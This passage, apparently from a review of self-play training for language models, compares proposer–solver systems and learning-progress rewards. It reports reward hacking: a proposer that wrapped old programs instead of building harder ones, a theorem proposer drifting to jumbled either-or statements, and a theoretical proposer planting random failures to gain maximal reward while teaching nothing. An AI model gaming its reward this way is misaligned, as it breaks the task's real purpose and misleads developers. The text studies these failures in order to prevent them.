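Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general 7B model:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 46.8% |
| Proposer follows instructions but gets no training of its own | 45.4% |
| Proposer sees no earlier puzzles | 43.8% |
| No induction puzzles | 43.8% |
| Deduction puzzles only | 43.3% |
| Model before any of this training | 39.8% |

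The learnability reward appears to contribute little. The model improved by 7 points with it and 5.6 without it. The difference could partly be chance, because some of the tests have only 30 problems and each model attempted them once. Even when the proposer isn't trained directly, it changes during the run because it shares a network with the solver. Showing the proposer earlier puzzles to depart from improved results more than rewarding it for difficulty.

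Several attempts to improve the proposer had no clear benefit. Extra rewards for complicated or unusual programs made no significant difference. In another experiment, the proposer had to build each new program on top of old ones so that the puzzles would get steadily harder, but it often wrote a program that just called the old one and returned the result. Removing comments from the programs lowered performance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the comments had given the solver hints that made some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable.

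### How much human data "zero data" contains

"Zero data" means that this last phase of training used no human-written questions or answers. The Qwen models had already learned from human text and code, and people chose Python, the three kinds of puzzle, the banned modules and the reward formula. They also supplied one example program, which returns its input, although Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

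People contribute more through the instructions to the proposer. These specify puzzles that need "deep algorithmic reasoning" and include suggested topics such as trees, heaps, recursion and dynamic programming. People still decided what the exercises should be about, even though they didn't have to write each one.

Qwen's 7B Coder model gained three times as much as Llama's 8B model, which also suggests how much a model's earlier training matters. The puzzles' rules were the same for both models, so they don't easily explain the difference. Only a run from random initial weights would remove the effect of earlier training altogether.

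Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They argue that someone who could interact only with Python might master every detail of the language but would never discover the knowledge built into real software, because that knowledge doesn't follow from Python's rules. They therefore kept the self-play but moved it into existing software projects.

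### Breaking and repairing real software

In Self-play SWE-RL, one model plants bugs in a project and then repairs them. The model is an early version of Meta's Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters. It receives a sandbox containing the project's source code and dependencies, but no description of known bugs or instructions for running tests.

As proposer, the model works out how to test the project, damages the code, and then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. It might remove the code that reads dates, along with the tests for reading dates. As solver, it receives the damaged project and the original versions of those tests, which specify how the software should behave. It succeeds if its repair passes them all. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix, so the problems also include the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

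The data gate checks that the tests pass before the damage and that some fail afterwards. It also restores each damaged file separately and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This prevents the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. To stop the solver from cheating, the system erases the project's version history, which contains the original code, and restores the original test files before marking the repair.

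The proposer earns 1 − 1.8s for a valid bug that the solver fixes in some but not all attempts, where s is the solver's success rate. It earns −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver fixes always or never, and −1 for an invalid bug. For valid bugs, the reward equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so both favour the same difficulty. Wei and colleagues put the ideal success rate at around 20 percent.

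Over 150 training steps, the model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same model for the same number of steps on the same projects, using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. This comparison is much stronger evidence than Absolute Zero's comparison with other groups' models, because only the source of the tasks differed. The benchmarks also describe issues in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never did.

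The system still relies heavily on human work. The proposer makes most of its bugs by deleting code that people wrote or undoing their improvements, so the solver trains mostly by restoring human programmers' work, even though nobody prepared it as an exercise.

The proposer's instructions also affected how much the solver learned. When told only to introduce bugs, the proposer mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. The solver learned more when the proposer was told to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when these removals were mixed with reversals of past changes. Training only on a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs worked less well than letting the model keep inventing new ones.

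The difficulty reward, by contrast, had almost no effect. A proposer rewarded for any valid bug did nearly as well as one rewarded according to the solver's success rate. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single number from eight attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer what makes a bug hard. Together with the result from Absolute Zero's untrained proposer, this suggests that the benefit comes mainly from a fresh supply of varied, checked problems, and much less from controlling their difficulty precisely.

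Precise control could be harmful. Wei and colleagues show that a sufficiently clever proposer could earn its maximum reward while teaching the solver nothing, whereas two Go players who keep improving against each other become better at Go. The proposer could plant code that fails at random on a chosen share of runs, then scramble the project so thoroughly that the solver can't find that code. Banning randomness wouldn't prevent this, because the failure could depend on a number calculated from the text of the solver's repair.

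A proposer could also keep setting one narrow type of problem, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers, and adjust the length to keep the solver at the ideal success rate. This argument is theoretical, but it applies to Absolute Zero too. Wei and colleagues recommend drawing on a wide range of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions during training.

### Practising with apps and tools

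A proposer that can read a whole project can find things to break in it, but an agent using apps often can't tell at the start which tasks are possible. For example, it can't sensibly set the task of requesting a refund for yesterday's payment before checking whether there was one. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making the proposer carry out its own task first.

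The proposer explores, announces a task and completes it. It marks subtasks along the way, and the system saves the state of the environment after each one and at the end. The solver starts from the same point and sees only the task description. It earns a reward of 1 if it finishes in the saved final state. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks it completed.

This partial credit matters on hard tasks. Suppose a task has three subtasks and no attempt completes them all, but some attempts complete one and others two. Their rewards are 1/3 and 2/3, so training can favour the better attempts. With pass-or-fail scoring, they would all get zero.

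The saved states also show that the task is possible, and nobody has to write a test for it. But if the proposer describes its task vaguely, a solver could follow the description correctly and still end in a different state.

The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 − |2s − 1|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer also earns small bonuses for each subtask and for each kind of action it uses. For eight attempts, the difficulty rewards of the three systems compare as follows:

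| Successful attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for tasks such as making payments and keeping to-do lists. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters completed 25.15 percent of the test tasks before training and 59.67 percent after self-play. It completed 62.65 percent when trained on human-written tasks instead. The gap between the two kinds of training was wider for a 4-billion-parameter model in two text-based worlds. On household chores in ALFWorld, the smaller model scored 85.07 percent after self-play and 95.71 percent after training on human-written tasks. On science tasks in ScienceWorld, it scored 42.92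 and 49.63 percent, respectively.

Training on self-play and then on human tasks gave the best result in all three environments, including 69.20 percent on AppWorld. The combined run had 200 more training steps than the run on human tasks alone, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Still, a developer who already has human tasks may benefit from self-play as a first stage.

A proposer that wrote tasks without trying them brought the AppWorld score to only 29.46 percent. That version had no saved state to check results against, so it treated the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct, a form of majority voting. Letting the proposer explore and complete its tasks raised the score to 45.83 percent, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.67 percent. Subtasks helped most on the most complex tasks and made little consistent difference on simple ones.

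Explorer-Zero replaces the human-written tasks and tests but not the human-built environment. The self-play agent still practised in AppWorld's apps, using the accounts of simulated people invented by AppWorld's creators. Liu and colleagues note that these creators reported five months of human effort on generating AppWorld's data.

### Tasks that no program can check

No program can decide whether a resignation letter is tactful or a short story is good. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier with a judge, a separate model that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a penalty for proposing similar tasks.

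This reward favours impossible requests, so a data gate keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most. If four answers all score 0.1, the proposer earns 0.9 before any penalty, but the task doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, so the gate will probably reject it. If the answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the proposer earns only 0.5, but the solver can learn much more from the task.

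A fixed judge would limit how far the solver could improve, because training stops helping once the judge can no longer tell the solver's answers apart. J-Zero therefore trains the judge too, on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver trains to answer questions. In others, the proposer splits a task into up to five parts, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer should be better than the solver's direct answer.

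The second assumption was wrong at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, and in the first round it preferred the combined answer in only 21.1 percent of cases. Most of those pairs therefore trained the judge on the wrong preference. The share rose above 50 percent in the fourth round and later reached about 70 to 80 percent. The solver's answers beat the proposer's from the start, although their win rate fell from 87.9 to about 66 percent as the tasks became harder.

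Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On average, J-Zero beat R-Zero, an earlier self-play method that treats the majority answer as correct, by 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero declined after two. Other language models graded the open-ended tasks, so those scores don't directly measure human preferences.

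Much of the human input comes through the judge. It started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model trained to score answers using preference data that people and AI curated together. For the 4B model, keeping this judge fixed preserved about two thirds of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero on checkable tasks and nearly half of it on open-ended ones. The rest of the lead came from training the judge. People also wrote the proposer's list of suitable tasks, which ranges from emails and travel plans to debugging.

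Chu and colleagues did not compare J-Zero with training on human-written tasks. J-Zero's benefits depended heavily on the starting model. It raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's scores by 1.9 points on checkable tasks and only 0.35 on open-ended ones.

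## Why self-set problems degrade in long training runs

J-Zero's ten rounds of steady improvement are unusual. Most systems in which a language model sets its own problems improve quickly at first, then stall or get worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations: the proposer learns to exploit its reward, bad problems get into the training data, or too little information enters the loop from outside.

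### Theorems that are hard but useless

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) blame the proposer's reward for the decline. They trained a system called Self-Guided Self-Play for about 200 rounds, much longer than in earlier studies, on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Most of the theorems were school to undergraduate maths problems that software had translated into Lean.

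Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, act as solver, proposer and judge. In each round, the proposer receives every theorem that the solver has never proved and writes an easier one that should help with it. The solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each practice theorem, and trains only on proofs that Lean accepts. The proposer's reward is

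reward = solve-rate score × judge score

The solve-rate score is 0 if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent of that round. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the share of successful attempts, as in Absolute Zero. The judge score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance, from 0 to 5, measures how useful the practice theorem is for its target. Complexity, from 0 to 4, measures how convoluted the theorem's conclusion is, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole judge score to 0.

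Suppose the solver proves a practice theorem in two of its eight attempts, which gives it a solve-rate score of 0.75. If the theorem is simple, has no unnecessary assumptions and has a relevance of 4, the judge score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A theorem that jumbles together unrelated alternatives gets no reward, even if the solver proves it equally often.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the judge, the proposer drifted towards jumbled theorems. Eventually, over 80 percent of its theorems had an either-or conclusion, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. An either-or statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so the proposer could probably add irrelevant clauses that confused the solver without making the theorem unprovable. Without the judge, the solver had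 more provable theorems to practise on, but it proved fewer of the original ones.

To estimate how far each method could go with unlimited training, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the number of outputs the model has generated, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. M is the number of outputs at which the share is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets how steep the curve is. The complete system's ceiling was 7 percent above that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems.

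The judge accounts for only part of that gain. Removing it lowered the ceiling from 67.1 to 65.5 percent, but the fitted ceilings vary by about 1.1 percent. The version with the judge was also ahead throughout training, which is stronger evidence that the judge helps because it doesn't depend on extrapolation. Showing the proposer unsolved theorems mattered more. A version with neither the unsolved theorems nor the judge did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though its problems were difficult for the solver.

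After 6.3 million outputs, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, did with four attempts at each. The comparison heavily favored the 7B model, which generated about 1,900 outputs per theorem, including its practice, and trained on the theorems themselves. Its progress on the hardest theorems is better evidence that self-play helps. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million outputs, and self-play proved almost 10 percent of these in 8 million.

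People also did some of the judge's work. After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's theorems and rewrote the judge's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The final instructions tell the judge to mark down either-or conclusions. The judge can therefore apply a rule against a known flaw, but the experiment doesn't test whether it would detect a new one.

The judge also stayed fixed throughout training. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to need a judge that learns, because the most useful practice changes as the solver improves. Chu and colleagues' results from training J-Zero's judge support this.

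Leaving the proposer untrained prevents it from learning to exploit its reward, but Bailey and colleagues found that this worked less well than training it without a judge. The solver soon mastered all the problems the fixed proposer was likely to write, which left it almost nothing to practise on.

The solver can also cause this degradation. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO, its attempts at each theorem soon became nearly identical. It then proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

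### What happens when bad problems get in

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the data gate matters more than the reward. In their experiments, the proposer writes short Python programs and the solver predicts their output, much like the deduction puzzles in Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero. The gate admits only programs that run without error and give the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero. When it is off, every proposal the system can parse gets in.

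The solver earned its reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The proposer's reward rose with the solver's failure rate, measured against either Python's output or the answer the proposer had claimed was right. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps with seven combinations of gate and rewards. They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language, described below. The table gives accuracy on separate test problems.

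| Data gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
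| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Model before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On the Python task, every gated run improved greatly, while every ungated run lost almost all of the model's initial ability.

Where the solver was rewarded for agreement, as in majority voting, a shared mistake reinforced itself. In this setup, each attempt's reward is the share of the 16 attempts that give the same answer. If eight attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other four all give different answers, the average reward is 0.33. The wrong answer earns 0.5 and the right one earns 0.25, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more common, which raises its reward further. Once all 16 attempts give that answer, nothing pushes the model away from it.

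The reward doesn't filter out bad problems either. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver's answers had converged on a false consensus, faulty problems earned more reward than sound ones, because agreement is easiest when the question is ambiguous. Within about 200 steps, the solver's answers to each problem matched almost perfectly and were almost always wrong.

The ungated runs that checked the solver's answers against Python's output failed for a different reason. Some programs don't produce the same output every time. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order on each run. The "correct" answer is then whatever Python printed on one particular run, so the solver's reward depends largely on luck.

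Pu and colleagues tested this explanation in the tiny language, which has 15 operations on whole numbers and gives every valid program exactly one output. Without a gate, solvers checked against the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy. Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse even in this language. An explicit gate therefore matters less when the environment rules out ambiguous problems and the solver is checked against the true output.

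*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, takes the study by Pu and colleagues to mean that training collapses by default if either the gate or the reward's link to the truth fails. But in the gated runs, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding the truth, which contradicts the second part. A gate may still not prevent collapse indefinitely when agreement is rewarded. Majority voting often collapsed even on human-written problems, and the gated runs may have been too short to show a later collapse.

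Pu and colleagues also report that, without a gate and with a solver rewarded for agreement, the model paradoxically collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the true output. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one wrong answer. In the tiny language, however, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended with higher accuracy (0.38 against 0.18), so the effect may not be general.

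### Small leaks and a shrinking supply

Pu and colleagues also tested a partly open gate, which admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed the check, using the rewards based on claimed outputs and agreement. When the gate admitted 5 percent of these programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 percent, but only 0.004 at 40 percent.

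With the 40 percent leak, the broader average over several kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above its starting value. A developer who watched only that average would have missed the model's near-total loss of the skill it was practising.

Opening the gate later in training still hurt accuracy. Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps, then introduced a 5 percent leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run whose gate stayed strict.

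Strict gating prevented collapse, but usable problems still became scarce. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's programs entered the data, mainly because few were at the right difficulty. In the run that used the true output for both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly up to step 440 by reusing old problems, and then stopped improving.

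### A gate that lets in broken questions

Python can reject a program that crashes, but it can't check whether a maths question in English makes sense. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no such outside check. Its solver answers each of the proposer's maths questions ten times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. The proposer's reward uses the formula for Explorer-Zero's difficulty reward, with agreement in place of success, so it is highest when half the attempts give the most common answer. The system then subtracts a penalty for repetition. The data gate admits questions on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree.

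The average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.1 percent over three rounds, then fell. Smaller models declined sooner, and one with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round.

The solver's answers may disagree because a question is hard, but also because it is ambiguous, lacks a condition or contradicts itself. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth, and was only 27.6 percent among the fifth-round questions that passed the gate. This is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues expected. They thought the gate would remove many invalid questions because agreement on them would be very low.

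They also tested whether the invalid questions did harm. They took a set of 1,273 questions, had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the 507 invalid ones, and trained one model on the original set and another on the repaired set. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 percent on seven maths tests. The model trained on the original set averaged 46.5 percent, barely above the untrained model's 46.2. This is strong evidence that invalid questions cause part of R-Zero's decline, because the two sets were otherwise the same.

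Wrong answer keys are probably a smaller cause. Huang and colleagues checked the keys against GPT-4o's answers and found that the share of correct keys fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds. But in another check, the 0.6B model began to decline when about 71 percent of its keys were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49 percent were. Huang and colleagues suspected that a loss of variety was more fundamental.

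### The same exercise in different words

R-Zero's questions became less varied. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the variety of word pairs in the questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again. The recovery was misleading because the questions had also become much longer, and longer text contains more different word pairs regardless of its content. The questions also became harder to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length rather than to a need for deeper reasoning.

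R-Zero's repetition penalty couldn't prevent this, because it compares only the wording of questions within one batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) gives examples of what it can miss. Three questions asked, in slightly different words, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Three others asked for the smallest n for which n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and differed only in those numbers. A model that can solve one question in either group learns little from the other two.

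R-Diverse translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, replaces words such as "apples" with neutral variable names, and compares the programs. It also stores questions from earlier rounds and penalises the proposer for repeating them. On the 4B model, the average maths score rose in every round and reached 52.6 percent after five, when R-Zero's score had fallen back to 42.9 percent.

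GPT-4o classed 71 percent of R-Zero's questions as repeats of earlier ones at first and 84 percent by the end, while R-Diverse's share fell from 59 to 53 percent. GPT-4o was instructed to answer "duplicate" when in doubt, so these percentages are probably too high, but the opposite trends are informative.

R-Diverse showed a smaller benefit when another group, Li, Huang and colleagues, compared it with R-Zero. Its best score over five rounds was 49.8 percent, only 0.7 points above R-Zero's best. But they confirmed that R-Zero repeats itself. Three types of question made up 59.5 percent of a sample from its fifth round. The penalty for repetition groups questions by wording, which had split the most common type into 22 groups. Because the penalty depends on the size of the group, the proposer received only a small penalty for repeating that type.

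Their system, R-Quest, rewards the proposer only for questions that are both valid and of a new kind. After ten rounds it scored 5.75 points above the original 4B model, and R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. R-Quest's best score came in the final round. However, its solver had first learned to recognise invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its ability to judge validity came from a much stronger model.

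### A little human data

The R-Few method of Yu and colleagues adds a small amount of outside material. It uses 1 to 5 percent (roughly 2,300 to 11,600) of the 232,000 web questions in WebInstruct. The proposer gets up to five of these questions as examples each time it writes a new one. The solver trains on a mixture of the WebInstruct questions and the proposer's questions, chosen so that it gets 30 to 70 percent of its attempts right.

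The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole collection.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The larger model did as well with 5 percent of the human questions, but the smaller one did not. R-Few also kept the length and variety of its questions stable, which suggests that the examples steadied the proposer. It is less clear that the steadier proposer raised the scores, because the solver also trained directly on the human data. Yu and colleagues did not report results for a model trained only on that 5 percent, which would have separated the two effects.

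### Weighing the explanations

A bad reward seems to explain why training plateaus, while bad data better explains why a model collapses. In Self-Guided Self-Play, Lean acts as a strict gate on the data because it guarantees that the solver never trains on a wrong proof. Without the judge, the proposer still exploited its reward, but this only wasted practice, and the solver continued to do better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the Python runs, which had no gate, the model lost skills it already had, even when its reward used the ground truth.

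How well a gate works also depends on the information it uses. Python's output doesn't depend on the model's answers, but R-Zero's gate used the solver's own votes and made the data worse.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) treats this shortage of information as the central problem. It argues that once a model has learned whatever its loop can still teach it, further training resembles self-distillation, in which a model learns to copy its own outputs. This explanation fits the stagnation under a strict gate, where the problems were sound but the proposer produced few new ones. It also fits the finding that showing the proposer unsolved human theorems helped.

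The explanation is hard to refute, however, because nearly every remedy brings in something from outside, whether a proof checker, a stronger model's labels or a few thousand human questions. R-Diverse fits it least well, because it adds no new questions or answers from people and mainly changes how the system measures repetition, yet it kept improving for five rounds. But it still relies on separately trained models to translate and compare the questions. A clearer test would keep the reward and the gate the same and vary only how much new material the proposer receives.

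Developers can act without first settling on one explanation. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a system for programming problems, trains the solver on a self-made problem only if it passes a validity check, and rewards the proposer for problems of intermediate difficulty. It also tracks whether the problems are collapsing into a single family of programs, but only for analysis, not to correct the training.

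## Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

Most of the proposers described so far are rewarded for problems of the right difficulty, even if practice can never improve the solver's performance on them. A solver that guesses coin tosses, for example, is right about half the time, which would earn Explorer-Zero's proposer its highest difficulty reward. Rewarding learning progress, the rate at which performance improves, avoids this because it compares the solver with an earlier version of itself.

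### Progress in numbers

Suppose an agent practises an activity in four sessions, and its average prediction errors are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Its reward is its progress, calculated as each error minus the next, which gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The reward stops when practice stops helping, even though the agent still makes some errors. Rewarding progress also avoids the noisy-TV problem, because an agent that already forecasts coin tosses as well as possible has the same error in every session and so gets no reward.

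The rewards for the learnable activity add up to 0.7, the difference between the first error and the last. An agent can therefore never earn more total reward from an activity than its initial error on that activity, so it has to find new activities to keep earning reward.

Real measurements are much noisier. If the coin-guessing solver makes eight attempts today and eight tomorrow, luck alone will make its two success rates differ by about 20 percentage points on average. A genuine improvement from 50 to 55 percent would be too small to distinguish from this noise. The solver would need about 800 attempts each day for that improvement to be twice the standard error.

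The solver changes during the time it takes to collect so many attempts. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) point out that past progress describes an earlier version of the solver and may not predict what practice would achieve now. Past progress also can't help choose among tasks the solver has never solved, because it is zero both for a task that is almost within reach and for one that is impossible.

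Many systems reward the absolute value of the change, so that the agent also returns to skills it is losing. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) recommends this form for models of curiosity in cognitive neuroscience too. But taking the absolute value turns noise into reward, because lucky and unlucky measurements no longer cancel out. With eight attempts per measurement, the coin-guesser would earn about 0.2 per comparison without learning anything.

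### A robot on a play mat

In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) tested learning progress on a Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot. They put it on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, crouch to bite, and swing a leg, and five numbers controlled the direction, depth and force of these movements. Its three sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. People walking past could also set off the third sensor.

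At first the robot had no information about which actions affected which sensors. It learned to predict the sensor readings that would follow each action, and usually chose the action it expected to improve these predictions most. It chose about one action in five at random.

A robot rewarded whenever its prediction error is lower than the previous one can earn reward without learning. In front of a television showing static, it can keep opening and closing its eyes. Closing them makes the view black and perfectly predictable, so its error drops every time. The learning method Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity prevents this by sorting experiences into regions of similar situations. It starts with one region and splits any region that collects too many examples. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors, so the robot compares its error when closing its eyes with its errors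 from earlier times it closed them, and finds no progress.

The regions also reduce the effect of noise, because the robot can average many errors from the same kind of situation. In their fuller 2007 account, Oudeyer and colleagues typically averaged about 25 recent errors in a region and compared the result with the same average from 15 trials earlier.

In the run they describe in most detail, the robot began with random movements, then spent a while looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then swung its leg without looking at the toy it could hit. After looking around one of the toys for a while, it repeatedly bit the right toy, and later it repeatedly hit the other one. In a run from the 2004 paper, the robot sometimes directed the right action at the right toy 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

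Nobody programmed this sequence, although the robot's design probably influenced it. Looking around requires two of the five numbers, biting requires three and hitting requires four, so the later activities had more combinations to learn. The researchers also supplied biting and hitting as ready-made movements, and the robot waited for the toys to stop moving before each new action.

Real runs took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues trained a model of the play mat on several thousand recorded actions and used it to simulate 200 more runs. Only 34 percent of these followed the full sequence, in which the robot first looks around and then learns to aim each action at the right toy. But the robot went through a period of repeated successful biting in every simulated run, and a similar period of successful hitting in 78 percent of them.

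On the play mat, the researchers compared rewarding progress only with random action, so the experiment does not show whether a simpler curiosity reward would have worked as well. But in a simpler simulated world that was partly unlearnable, the same method learned faster than both random action and traditional methods for choosing training examples.

### People also notice progress

The robot's designers took inspiration from infants, but for years there was little direct evidence that people track their own progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game. In each of 250 rounds, a player picked one of four families of monsters, saw a member of that family, and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three families the monster's appearance determined its preference, by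 rules of increasing difficulty, while in the fourth the preference was random.

The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families because a test would follow. This group spent 37 percent of its rounds on the random family, compared with 23 percent for players who could do as they liked. The players expecting a test still learned more overall, but some of them apparently mistook their low success rate on the random family for a sign that it most needed study.

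Ten and colleagues then modelled how attractive each family was to each player:

U = w₁ · (recent success rate) + w₂ · (recent progress)

They measured the success rate over the player's last 15 attempts at that family, and progress as the change in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those attempts. The weights w₁ and w₂ differed between players. For more than 70 percent of players, whether or not they expected a test, a model with both terms fitted better than one with either term alone.

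Of the players whose choices mostly followed progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those mainly drawn to low success rates. The second group also spent more of their time on the random family. Attention to progress may have caused this difference, but the researchers did not assign people to these strategies, so the groups could also have differed in other ways. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues similarly found that people doing another task were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning faster there.

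### Predicting progress on untried goals

An agent can easily track its progress on four families of monsters or a few regions of a play mat, but an agent that takes its goals from language may have millions of them. Testing it regularly on every goal takes too much computation. If it updates its record only for goals it has practised, it misses improvements that carry over to similar goals. People can group the goals by hand, but they must know in advance which goals belong together.

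Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to estimate its own chance of success. Their agent acts in Little-Zoo, a text world where each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects. A separately trained version of the same model reads a goal and outputs a probability of success, C. The system also keeps earlier versions of this estimator, and calculates progress on goal g as

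|C_now(g) − C_past(g)|

If the current estimator gives a goal a 60 percent chance of success and the older one gave it 35 percent, progress is 0.25, even if the agent has never attempted that goal. This works because the estimator learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so an attempt to grow one plant also changes its estimates for other plants.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN and other methods on 25,000 goals, 80 percent of them impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow plants first. Only 0.1 percent of the goals involved growing carnivores, the hardest kind. After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made goal groups that brought a 248-million-parameter agent to at least 90 percent success on every kind of achievable goal. A method with human-made groups learned faster, but its designers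 had told it which goals were impossible.

The estimator also worked on goals outside the training set. Its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracks only practised goals and assumes zero for the rest. Its error on carnivores was 0.30. The test measured the accuracy of predicted success, not predicted progress. Predicted progress may be less accurate because it is the difference between two predictions.

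MAGELLAN still depends on luck to find the first success at a new kind of goal. Late in training, it picks one goal in five at random and the rest by estimated progress. If the agent has never grown a carnivore and MAGELLAN estimates no progress on carnivore goals, one will come up only about once in 5,000 episodes. Gaven and colleagues also caution against applying results from a small model in a controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world.

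Pappalardo and colleagues studied the problem of the first success in Craftax, a survival and crafting game, using 256 goals written in English. When every goal counted equally, choosing goals by absolute progress worked better than choosing them at random or by intermediate difficulty. This is direct evidence for preferring progress to difficulty, at least with a fixed list of goals.

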